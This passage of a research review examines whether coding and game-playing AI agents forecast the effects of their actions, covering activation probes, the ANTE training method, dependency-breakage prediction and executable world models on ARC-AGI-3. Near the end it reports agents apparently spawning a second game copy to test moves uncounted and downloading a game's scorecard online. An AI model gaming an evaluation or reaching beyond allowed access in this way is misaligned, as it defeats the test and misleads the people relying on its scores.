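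When a model wrote a test, the same kind of information also passed through the words it had already written, such as `assert compute(4) ==`, before it gave the expected value. These results are causal and concern a task that coding agents do routinely, but the researchers were partly tracing the influence of a misleading word. An agent could use an internal prediction of a test result that came from a comment and doesn't match what the code does.

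### Inside a coding agent at work

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) probed two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, working as coding agents on repository issues. They collected 22,714 runs and evaluated the program after every edit. They used the probes to predict whether the current program parsed, passed the benchmark's tests, failed fewer tests than at the start, or failed a test that the original program had passed.

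Silva and colleagues evaluated the probes by AUC. For a probe that detects whether the program passes the tests, AUC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment when the program passes than to one when it fails, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probe had an AUC of 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna.

The probes could also predict, to some extent, whether the program would pass later in the run. For Laguna on SWE-bench Verified, the AUC fell from about 0.77 for the current program to 0.55 for the program 25 steps later. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of issues, it fell from about 0.82 to 0.65, and was still about 0.60 at 50 steps. Silva and colleagues call this a "latent programming horizon" and conclude that the agents anticipate programs they haven't written yet.

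There are simpler explanations for the probe's accuracy. The activations may contain signs of how hard the issue is, which would help to predict success any number of steps ahead. The median run had only two edits in about 50 steps, so the program may not have changed between the current step and the predicted one. An unedited program always fails the benchmark's tests, so a probe could beat chance just by detecting whether the agent had made an edit. The agent may also have run some tests, in which case the probe could be picking up the results from the terminal text.

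As a control, the researchers trained probes on shuffled labels, and these probes scored 0.5. This doesn't address any of those explanations, because shuffled labels are unpredictable whatever the activations contain. A better control would predict success from the issue's difficulty, the number of edits so far and the latest test results, then check how much adding the activations improves the prediction.

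Silva and colleagues state that their results don't establish that the agents use this information. Their probes also read broad facts about the program, such as whether it passes its tests, rather than the values of variables during a run. None of the studies described above reads that kind of program state in a working coding agent, or alters it to see whether the agent's next action changes. There don't seem to be any published probes of CWM's activations, as opposed to the written traces described in *CWM*.

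Silva and colleagues suggest altering an agent's activations along a probe's direction and measuring the effect on its next edit. The alteration would have to be quite specific to provide evidence of planning. An agent pushed towards "the tests pass" might stop working because it takes the job to be finished. It would be stronger evidence if changing the predicted result of only one possible edit led the agent to choose a different edit.

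## Agents that forecast the effect of an action before taking it

Some agents write down what they expect an action to do before they take it. These forecasts are much easier to study than activations because anyone can compare them with the results. An experimenter can also change a forecast and see whether the agent still takes the same action. But a forecast may not influence the action that follows it. For example, an agent that has decided to run the tests may first write that they will pass, but it might have run them whatever it wrote.

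### When running the code is easier than predicting it

Most coding agents work in a container where they can run the project's tests and undo most bad edits. If the tests take ten seconds, predicting their results saves little time. Prediction is more useful when the tests take hours, when a command can't be undone, or when an edit might break something the tests don't cover.

Lin and colleagues' experiment with agents that couldn't run project code didn't show whether the agents had predicted the results they couldn't see. What agents write as they work could help answer this, but there don't seem to be any published counts of how often ordinary coding agents state what they expect from a command, how often they are right, or what they do when they are wrong. Counting would take fairly little effort, since developers such as Meta already have large collections of records of agents' work.

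Meta's report on CWM includes one example of this behaviour. CWM writes a solution to a contest problem, makes up test inputs, states the outputs it expects, and compares them with what the program returns. Meta selected this example and doesn't say how often CWM does this. It's also hard to tell whether CWM got the expected outputs by tracing its program or by solving the problem for those inputs, because both methods give the same outputs when the program is correct. Programmers also state expected outputs when they write unit tests, and the tests are useful because those outputs don't come from the code.

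### Agents with an exact copy of their environment

An agent with an exact copy of its environment could try an action there instead of predicting its effect. A coding agent, for example, could copy the repository and run a command in the copy first. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether agents benefit from such a copy in games and simulated physical tasks. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way through a 3D scene, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

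At every step, the agent could either act or try an action in a clone of the current environment to see the action's true result. The researchers tested nine models that take images as well as text. The next table shows the share of tasks in which each model used the clone at least once, and the share it completed with and without access to the clone.

| Model | Used the clone | Success without access | Success with access |
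|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six models did worse with access to the clone, and only the two GPT-5 models did better. The usage rates imply about 680 tasks per model, so gains of one or two points could easily be chance. Llama 4 Maverick used the clone in almost every task and lost the most. (The study also found that some models consulted a simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, but that was for questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator and its predictions could be wrong.)

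Results got even worse when Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting. The agents often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. On the image questions, they mostly used simulation to confirm a single guess and rarely compared several possibilities.

Part of the loss may come from the test's limit on turns. In the published procedure, each simulated action uses up a turn, so an agent that simulates everything has fewer turns left for real actions and could fail more often even if it interpreted every simulation perfectly. Agents also tended to fail tasks in which they called the clone more often, but this may be because difficult tasks prompt more calls.

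The models had no training in using the clone, most are now old, and none of the tasks involved code. The study is still a useful warning that an agent can have correct predictions available and fail to use them well.

Some projects, such as SWE-World and Qwen-AgentWorld, train a separate network to act as the simulator. Because the simulator is outside the agent, researchers could check a log to see whether the agent consulted it before acting. However, SWE-World used its simulator for training and for choosing among finished attempts instead.

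### Training an agent on its own forecasts

In *ANTE* ("Anticipate, Then Execute"), Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that forecasts the effect of every action before taking it. Each forecast is then checked against the result of real execution.

The agent starts each message with reasoning and ends it with a single command. In a short block between the two, it summarizes in one sentence what it has established so far and forecasts whether a test will pass, fail or give no clear result, and whether the command will run without crashing. It marks the forecast "trust" or, if it isn't sure, "abstain", and takes the action either way.

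In one training example, the agent investigates a bug that makes a web address return a "not found" error. It writes a script to reproduce the bug and predicts that the script will run cleanly and report a failure. This prediction is correct if the bug exists.

The researchers took 12,500 successful runs by stronger models on 6,729 repository issues, corrected the forecasts to match what had happened, and fine-tuned their agent on the corrected runs. For comparison, they trained one agent on the same runs without the block, and another with only the summary, which works as a kind of memory. They then trained all three agents with reinforcement learning on the same set of issues, rewarding them for each issue fixed.

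ANTE received two further training signals. A prediction loss made the agent more likely to predict the result that had occurred. The other signal adjusted the credit for individual steps that run a test. Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind gives every step in an attempt the same credit, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for all attempts at that issue. If one of three attempts succeeds, each of its steps gets 2/3, and each step in the failed attempts gets −1/3, even if the step was sensible.

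$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \Delta_{i,t}$$

Here $A_i$ is the shared credit for attempt $i$, and $\Delta_{i,t}$ is the adjustment for step $t$. The adjustment depends on how the agent's forecasts turned out from that step onwards, compared with other steps on the same issue where it made the same prediction. A correct trusted forecast normally scores +0.05, an incorrect one scores −0.0625, and abstaining scores −0.02.

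With these numbers, an agent doesn't need much confidence to trust a forecast. If the forecast is right with probability $q$, trusting it is better than abstaining when

$$0.05q - 0.0625(1-q) > -0.02$$

which means that $q$ has to be above about 0.38. The agent marked forecasts as trusted twice as often by the end of training, but the reward would encourage that even if its forecasts were still quite unreliable.

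### What the forecasts cover

Ge and colleagues illustrate their aim with an agent that has to fix one failing test in a repository with 242 tests. The agent considers changing the output of the function `parse()`, predicts that this would break the code that calls the function, and chooses a different edit. An agent that did this would be planning in Carlsmith's sense, because it would have rejected an action because of the outcome it predicted.

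But the repository version of ANTE can't record that forecast in the part of its prediction that is checked against execution. Before an edit, the instructions require the agent to put "no clear result" in the test field, so it can only predict whether the editing command will run. It predicts a test result only when it is about to run a test, after making the edit. In the training data, just 13% of steps ran a test with a result that the checker could read.

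The agent can still think about an edit's consequences in its reasoning, but nothing checks those predictions directly. In the example with the web address, the agent had also apparently decided to run the command before forecasting its result. Its reasoning reads "Let me run this to confirm the failure", and the forecast comes after that but before the command.

In a second version of ANTE, for tasks in a terminal, the agent predicts at every step whether its current approach will eventually pass the task's hidden tests. This is closer to a forecast of consequences. A sensible agent might abandon an approach it expects to fail, but Ge and colleagues don't report how often the agent changed its approach after predicting failure.

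### Accuracy can rise without better prediction

During reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter agent went from predicting 44% of test results correctly to predicting 69%. The starting figure is below the 50% expected from guessing "pass" or "fail" at random, probably in part because a prediction of "no clear result" counts as wrong when the test does give one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to predict "pass" or "fail" instead of "no clear result".

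A simple rule could also do quite well by predicting a failure before the first edit and a pass afterwards, because agents often write a script that reproduces the bug, run it, make an edit and run it again. This rule wouldn't require any understanding of the edit. The paper doesn't compare ANTE's forecasts with it.

Another complication is that the agent chooses the actions whose results it predicts, so its accuracy can rise because its actions change. This happens in one of the paper's examples, which involves an issue in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Before reinforcement learning, the agent wrote a script to reproduce the bug and predicted that the script would report a failure and exit with an error, but it passed. After reinforcement learning, the agent made the same prediction about a different script, which did fail as predicted.

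Ge and colleagues present this as a sharper forecast, but the change was in the script. An agent that gets better at writing scripts that do what it intends will also get better at predicting what they do. The forecast here may even have come true for the wrong reason, because the script's message was "UNEXPECTED: No module pages found in either format".

The forecasts contain some information about whether an attempt will succeed. The final forecast matched the outcome in 73.2% of attempts. Always predicting success would be right about 57% of the time, because the agent fixes about that share of the benchmark's issues. The model that predicts test results in SWE-World judged 63.2% of the same attempts correctly, even though it was given the correct patch. However, the agent has usually run some tests by the end of an attempt, so its final forecast is partly a judgement about results it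 already has.

### Where ANTE's improvement comes from

At 32 billion parameters, ANTE fixed 57.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.0% for the agent without memory or forecasts. The following table shows what each addition contributed at three model sizes. Each row adds to the agent in the row above, and all the agents were trained with reinforcement learning.

| Agent | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
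|---|---|---|---|
| No memory or forecasts | 24.4% | 41.8% | 51.0% |
| Memory | 25.2% | 43.4% | 52.4% |
| Forecasts with a prediction loss | 25.4% | 43.6% | 54.2% |
| Credit for individual steps | 27.2% | 46.2% | 57.2% |
| Choosing among actions by forecast | 28.6% | 48.6% | 57.8% |

At 32 billion parameters, memory accounts for 1.4 points of the 6.2-point gain, forecasts with a prediction loss for 1.8, and step credit for 3.0. At the two smaller sizes, adding forecasts to memory raised the score by only 0.2 points, or one issue in 500. These differences are uncertain because the researchers evaluated several of the agents only once. The margins of error they do report come from running the same trained agent three times, so they don't include how much the score would vary if the training were repeated.

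Step credit accounts for about half of the gain at 32 billion parameters, but it could help without the agent consulting its forecasts. It gives the agent more detailed feedback during training, and may teach it to write tests that behave as it expects. An agent that tests better would fix more issues even if it chose its edits as before. The agent may have switched to tests with more predictable results, but it didn't simply add easy tests to collect rewards, since the number of steps and the share of forecasts that could be scored stayed about the same during training.

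Changing a trained agent's forecasts would test whether they influence its choices. If they do, replacing "pass" with "fail" just before the agent issues a command should sometimes change that command. Preventing the agent from writing forecasts should also lower its score. Ge and colleagues report neither test for the agents trained with reinforcement learning.

They did run the earlier, fine-tuned agents without the instructions for the block. The score fell from 24.8% to 22.2% at 7 billion parameters and from 41.4% to 40.2% at 14 billion, but rose from 46.4% to 48.8% at 32 billion. So the largest agent, at least at that stage, didn't need to write forecasts to do well. These results are weak evidence about the effect of forecasting, because the differences are small, each comes from single runs, and leaving out the instructions removes the memory as well as the forecasts.

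Results on terminal tasks also hint that training on predictions can help even when the agent doesn't state any. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the 9-billion-parameter agent without memory or forecasts solved 18.0%. Memory raised this to 20.2%, forecasts with a prediction loss to 22.5%, and step credit to 24.7%. Ge and colleagues also reproduced ECHO, an earlier method that trains an agent to predict the terminal's output but doesn't have it forecast before acting. ECHO reached 21.4% with the same starting model and pool of training tasks.

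That is only about one point below the agent with forecasts and a prediction loss, so stating the forecast may add little beyond learning from the predictions. On another set of terminal tasks, the agent with forecasts but no step credit scored 39%, compared with 43% for the agent with only memory.

### Gains on CRUXEval and unrelated tests

The 32-billion-parameter version of ANTE also did better than the agent without memory or forecasts on ordinary questions unrelated to repositories, when both were asked to reason step by step.

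| Test | No memory or forecasts | ANTE |
|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, output prediction | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| CRUXEval, input prediction | 72.2% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, output prediction | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, science questions | 72.8% | 83.2% |

ANTE's smallest gain on any of the eleven tests was in predicting outputs on CRUXEval, where it answered about 14 more of the 800 questions correctly. Its largest gain was in competition maths, although that test has only 30 problems and the gain was five of them. If ANTE had mainly become better at simulating programs, we would expect its largest gains to be in output prediction.

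A more general change, such as a habit of checking answers, would fit this pattern better. In one published example, ANTE proposes an input for a CRUXEval function, then traces the function several times to check that the input works. The comparison agent traces the function once, makes a mistake and doesn't check. It's also possible that the comparison agent lost some general ability during training and ANTE didn't. The paper gives no scores on these tests for the original Qwen3-32B model. Those scores would help show whether ANTE improved or the comparison agent got worse.

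### Choosing the action with the best forecast

In the last row of the earlier table, forecasts determine what the agent does. When the agent abstains or predicts a failure, it writes three alternative messages, each with its own forecast and command. A fixed rule scores the original and the three alternatives, and the agent runs the command from the highest-scoring candidate. If the original ties for the highest score, the agent runs the original command.

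This system is designed to plan, since it compares the predicted outcomes of several actions and takes the action with the best one. It looks only one action ahead, and a rule outside the network compares the outcomes. The network may do nothing similar when it picks a command by itself.

Ge and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by choosing in this way. Suppose that $v^*$ is the true expected score of the best available action, and $\hat{v}$ that of the action with the best forecast. Then

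$$v^* - \hat{v} \le U\sqrt{2\,\delta}$$

where $U$ is the highest possible score and $\delta$ measures the error in the worst forecast. More exactly, $\delta$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of an action's results and the predicted ones, and it is zero when they are the same.

For example, suppose an action scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. One edit has a 90% chance of passing, but the agent estimates 70%. Another has a 50% chance, but the agent estimates slightly above 70%. The agent therefore chooses the second edit and loses 0.4 in expected score. The worst forecast has a $\delta$ of about 0.12, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.48.

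The theorem shows that accurate forecasts are enough for good choices if the agent uses them to choose its actions. It doesn't apply to an agent that writes forecasts and then ignores them. ANTE's procedure also states a single result for each action instead of giving probabilities for the possible results, which weakens the guarantee.

Another problem is that the scoring rule favours optimistic forecasts. A command earns 3 points if the agent predicts a pass, 1 if it predicts no clear result and 0 if it predicts a failure, plus 1 if the agent expects the command to run cleanly. A script that reproduces a bug should fail before the bug is fixed, but the command scores only 1 if the agent correctly predicts that failure and 4 if it wrongly predicts a pass.

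In a similar example from the paper, Django, a framework for building websites, accepted web addresses that contained newline characters. The agent abstained at step 7, and the four candidates scored 4, 2, 1 and 0. The winning candidate was to run a reproduction script, which the agent predicted would pass because it believed that Django already rejected such addresses. The script failed. The agent took the failure as confirmation of the bug and added a check for these characters, which fixed the issue. Running the script was useful because it produced information, even though the forecast that led the rule to select it was wrong.

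Choosing actions by forecast let the agents fix about three more of the 500 issues at 32 billion parameters, 12 more at 14 billion and seven more at 7 billion. The paper doesn't compare this with choosing at random among the four candidates, so some of the gain may come from reconsidering doubtful actions rather than from the forecasts. At the smallest size, the procedure used 31% more tokens than a single attempt, while four complete attempts used more than four times as many.

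### Predicting what a change will break elsewhere

Predicting an action's effect should be more useful when the agent's tests can't reveal the damage it would cause. Ge and colleagues describe a Django patch that passed all its target tests but broke authentication for sites with custom user accounts. The agent tried to run the authentication tests, couldn't get them to start, and submitted the patch anyway.

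In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) study a wider version of this problem, where a change is correct within one repository but breaks other software that depends on it. They train a model to predict which services, libraries and other components a proposed change will break.

The usual approach is to trace dependencies and flag every component with a recorded connection to the changed code. This raises false alarms, since many of these components keep working after a given change. It also misses unrecorded connections, such as one service reading another's database directly. In the researchers' artificial systems, about a third of the broken components could be reached only through an unrecorded connection.

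The researchers collected training data by restoring a system to the same state several times, making a different change each time and running everything to see what broke. An agent's ordinary records don't allow this comparison because they contain only the change the agent made.

The researchers measured accuracy by F1, which falls with both missed breakages and false alarms. On 90 changes to artificial systems, a language model with half a billion parameters scored 0.571, compared with 0.431 for tracing dependencies. The model did better than tracing when connections were missing from the record, but worse when they were recorded. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored higher than either when given the type of change and facts about each component's connections. These consequences can therefore be predicted from experience, but the experiment gives no evidence that a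 language model is especially good at predicting them.

In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on such outcomes. The agent first listed the components that a change might affect, then chose which ones to update before the change went live. Its score was

$$J = 1 - 0.25\,n_{\text{broken}} - 0.05\,(n_{\text{fixes}} + 1)$$

where $n_{\text{broken}}$ is the number of components left broken and $n_{\text{fixes}}$ is the number updated in advance. Training raised the average score from 0.721 to 0.773 on artificial systems, and from 0.453 to 0.613 on real libraries that it hadn't seen in training.

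The researchers also trained 3-billion-parameter agents by methods modelled on CWM and Qwen-AgentWorld, which learn to predict what an agent itself will observe. These agents scored 0.548 and 0.571 on the real libraries, better than the untrained agent but worse than the one that had learned about damage elsewhere. Both were the researchers' own small versions, so the scores don't show how well the original models would do.

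This is evidence that learning about consequences can improve an agent's choices, but in this task the right action follows almost directly from the prediction, because a component that will break should be updated. The experiment also has no comparison agent that received the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, and it can't distinguish better predictions from better choices.

### Why a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision

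Su and colleagues found that a forecast's accuracy didn't determine how useful it was. Their scoring formula shows why. Suppose a change will break components A and B, and the agent updates exactly the components it expects to break.

| Predicted to break | F1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| A | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The penalty is 0.25 for missing B and 0.05 for each unnecessary update. The forecast with three false alarms therefore leads to a better result than the one that misses a breakage, despite having a lower F1.

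An agent choosing between two changes can overestimate the damage from both by one component and still pick the right one, but a high F1 won't help if it ranks them in the wrong order. Across the forecasts that the researchers compared, accuracy in picking the less harmful of two changes had a correlation of −0.93 with the damage caused by bad choices, compared with −0.56 for F1.

They also added random errors to the true outcomes until the F1 score matched their trained models' score. Compared with these altered outcomes, the trained models' forecasts led to better decisions about which components to update but worse decisions about which change to make. A benchmark that scores only prediction accuracy, such as CRUXEval, would not detect this difference.

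An agent can also use forecasts to decide when to run a test. The researchers estimated the probability that a component would break by asking the model for up to 64 forecasts and counting how many included that break. Under the formula's penalties, an agent that can only update a component or leave it alone should update it when the probability of a break is above 20%. If the agent can also check the component first, at a penalty of 0.02, checking is the best choice when the probability is between 10% and 60%. Outside that range, the result is too unlikely to change the decision to justify the penalty.

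Checking every component worked better than relying on the forecasts. Updating components according to the forecasts gave an average score of 0.757, and tracing dependencies gave 0.685. Checking every component gave 0.780 after a penalty of 0.02 per check, and 0.826 when the penalty was 0.01. Much the same applies to an ordinary coding agent with a fast test suite, which can check its changes quickly.

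The forecasts were more helpful for deciding when to do a trial run of the whole system. Always doing a trial run gave a score of 0.823 at an average cost of 0.050. Using the forecasts to decide gave the same score at a cost of 0.010.

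## Agents that write a program to model their environment

ANTE's forecasts come from the network itself. An agent can instead write a program that imitates its environment and run it to get predictions. If the program has the rules right, the agent can try thousands of moves in it and send only the best sequence to the real environment. The agent has to work out the rules and write them down correctly, but it doesn't have to be good at output prediction, just as an astronomer can write a simulator of the solar system without being able to calculate orbits in her head.

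Current systems build on work from 2024. WorldCoder, by Tang, Key and Ellis, wrote a Python program from its interactions with an environment, revised the program when it didn't match the recorded transitions, and planned with it. Dainese and colleagues used tree search to write such programs, with a language model generating and repairing the candidates. These systems showed that language models could write usable simulators, but they didn't show that a capable coding agent performs better with one.

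### Games without instructions

The best recent evidence comes from a benchmark of small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which an agent has to explore, work out the goal and what its actions do, and plan, all without instructions. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few actions, such as moving or clicking on a cell. Twenty-five of the games are public, with six to ten levels each, and later levels usually add new rules.

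The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If it completes a level in $a$ actions and the human baseline is $h$, the level's score is

$$S = \min\left((h/a)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and the score for each game is capped at 100%. Thinking doesn't lower the score, so the benchmark rewards agents that work out the consequences of an action before taking it. In a repository with a fast test suite, the incentive is nearly the opposite, because an agent can quickly test a change.

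### One pass through the cycle

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) built a system on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Rodionov prompted Codex to maintain a Python program that represents the game's state, predicts the effect of each action and searches for a plan. Rodionov provided empty templates and some helper scripts, but no information about any particular game.

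The aim of the public game cd82 is to reproduce a target picture. One action rotates a container of paint, and another dips it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, playing without such a system, had seen both effects by its sixth move. But it never combined them into a plan to turn the container to the right side and then dip it, and it scored 0%.

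Suppose Rodionov's agent first dips once, which paints the top of the picture, and then rotates once, which moves the container from the top to the right. It writes two rules into its program: a rotation is a quarter turn clockwise, and a dip paints the side where the container is. A verifier replays the recorded actions through the program and finds that the results match every recorded frame. The agent then uses the program to search for a way to paint the remaining sides it needs, and finds a plan with four moves. Another script, the plan executor, sends these moves to the real game one at a time and compares each new frame with the program's prediction.

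| Planned move | Program's prediction | Real game | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dip | Right side painted | Right side painted | Continues |
| Rotate | Container at the bottom | Container back at the top | Stops |
| Rotate | Container on the left | Not sent | |
| Dip | Left side painted | Not sent | |

This mistake is an invented example of a general problem. After one rotation, "a quarter turn clockwise" and "swap between top and right" fit the record equally well, so the verifier couldn't distinguish between them. The agent now has a frame that rules out the quarter turn. It corrects the program, checks it against the whole record again and makes a new plan. Rodionov's controller also repeatedly prompts the agent to replace special cases with shared rules, on the theory that a simpler program is more likely to work on the next level.

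With GPT-5.4, the real agent solved all six levels of cd82 in 147 moves and scored 100%. Across the 25 public games, it averaged 41.29% and completed 8. With GPT-5.5, it averaged 58.12% and completed 15, but it made 1,586 moves on the first level of dc22 without solving it. With GPT-5.4, it had solved four levels of that game. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong program early and keeps planning with it.

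ARC Prize measured GPT-5.5 at 0.43% the same month, but most of the gap between that score and that of Rodionov's agent may have nothing to do with the written program. ARC Prize used different games, gave the model no tools and discarded its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and a summary of older history. Memory alone evidently makes a large difference, and Rodionov's agent had plenty of it.

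### A program compared with written notes

Rodionov then took the system apart. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of a simpler Codex agent, all of which could run Python:

- The "text" version had to keep a written description of how the game works.
- The "program" version also had to maintain a runnable model and a planner.
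- The "simplified" version also received regular prompts to simplify its model.
- The "verified" version also received fixed templates and verifier scripts, and had to reproduce every recorded frame exactly.

Each version played each public game once per setting. These are the average scores.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
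| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring a program and adding nothing else lowered the score in three of the four settings. The largest drop was 7.7 points, but the per-game scores imply a standard error of about 5 points for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The results show no consistent benefit from the requirement. The verified version scored highest in every setting, sometimes by less than a point over the simplified version, and used about two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version. Since it added templates, scripts and the exact-match requirement together, we can't tell which of them helped.

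The program added even less with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in a slightly updated system. At the highest reasoning effort, the text version scored 95.97% and the verified version 98.77%. Both completed all 183 levels, and the text version needed 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. GPT-5.6 came out after the games were public, so its training data may have included material about them.

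So an already capable agent gained little or nothing from having to write a program, and somewhat more from having to write one and check it. It may still have needed a model of the game, because the prompt for the text version also made it the agent's main objective to "build and maintain a world model of the game" and told it to plan with that model. The agent in the text version could also write throwaway scripts, and Rodionov doesn't count how often it did. The study compares ways of writing a model down, and has no condition in which the agent was only told to win.

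### Programs that nobody asked for

Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to that condition in *PRO-LONG*. They gave ordinary coding agents a file that records every move and board, and a prompt of about 30 lines that neither requires nor emphasises world models. Some of the agents still wrote a world model.

In the game m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 wrote functions that predict where both blocks go, extended them when later levels added switches, and searched over the blocks' joint positions for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, while the same agent without the file averaged 34.2%. In another game, Claude Fable 5 wrote a script similar to Rodionov's verifier, which it had not been given. It used the script to replay its recorded moves through its own simulator and compare the predicted boards with the real ones, then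 corrected a rule based on the result.

Fox and colleagues say this happens frequently, but they don't count how often. About 61% of GPT-5.5's tool calls ran Python, but some of those calls may only have read the board or the log. The scores suggest that detailed instructions to write a simulator help only a little. With GPT-5.5 and at most 500 actions per game, the agent with the file averaged 41.2%, and Rodionov's May system, whose prompt runs to about 600 lines, scored 45.1%. Without the file, the plain coding agent scored 24.0%.

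Rodionov's early experiments offer similar evidence. An agent using GPT-5.4 appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could have tried moves that wouldn't count against it. Rodionov later closed this loophole. The older models that Qian and colleagues tested had such a copy available, but mostly ignored or misused it.

Newer models also write down rules when they can't run code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra turned games into compact logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and used them to track the state and plan. In the standard test, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, it scored 62.7% on non-public games. It scored 99.9% when it could also keep its private reasoning. When it had a sandbox for running code, it also wrote simulators and planners. The Decoder describes similar behaviour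 in Claude Opus 5, which came up with its own equations for reflections. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, says the key question is how robust this ability is.

Shorthand notes can't be executed, so without a sandbox the network itself has to work out what they imply. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which leaves little room for trial and error. This result is probably better evidence of prediction by the network than any result an agent gets with a Python simulator. It is also harder to check, because the score is highest when the model retains reasoning that outsiders can't read.

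All of this work used games where mistakes have serious consequences and the rules fit in a page or two of code. In everyday software work, the closest equivalent to these simulators may be a mock, a small stand-in for an outside service that programmers write to test their code without calling the real one.

### Whether a model outside the network counts

When an agent searches inside its program and sends the resulting moves to the game, there is little doubt that the plan depends on a model. An experimenter could confirm this by changing one rule in the program and checking whether the planner returns a different plan. This would be far harder with a network's activations. But some moves may not have come from the planner, since Rodionov's agents could bypass the executor in May and had no instruction to use it in July. Rodionov has published the records but doesn't report what share of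 the moves came from a search.

Researchers have not settled whether a program that an agent writes to model its environment counts as the agent's own model. Rodionov calls the program an "internal model" in the May paper but describes the programs as "external Python artifacts" in July. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates code that an agent writes for its own use from the language model's internal abilities. The disagreement is mostly about whether "internal" means inside the agent or inside the network.

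Carlsmith's planning condition applies to systems, and a coding agent is a system made of a language model, its files and the commands it can run. On that reading, the game agents easily meet the condition. Requiring all the planning to happen inside the network would also exclude MuZero, whose network makes the predictions but whose tree search is ordinary code. Where the model of the environment is stored also hardly matters for an argument about what AI systems will do. If an agent chose its actions using a program, and the program predicted that some action would give it control of a server, the agent would be just as likely to take that action as if the prediction had come from its activations.

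One objection is that the agent often writes the program because the prompt asked for it. Carlsmith doesn't count a language model as planning just because it writes an excellent business plan on request. The comparison is imperfect, since the game agent acts on its own plan. Still, planning with a program when told to shows only that an agent can do so, not that the same network does anything similar when it fixes a bug under an ordinary prompt. The unprompted simulators in *PRO-LONG* weaken this objection but don't remove it, because they also come from games where simulation is unusually useful.

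The first answer fits Carlsmith's wording better, but it covers less than it seems to, because the written program models so little of the agent's situation. In another of Rodionov's early runs, an agent playing dc22 appears to have gone online and downloaded a scorecard or something similar for the game. A program that simulates coloured cells couldn't have predicted what a web search would find. The decision to look for the answers must have come from the network, and the program offers no evidence about whether the network based that decision on a forecast.
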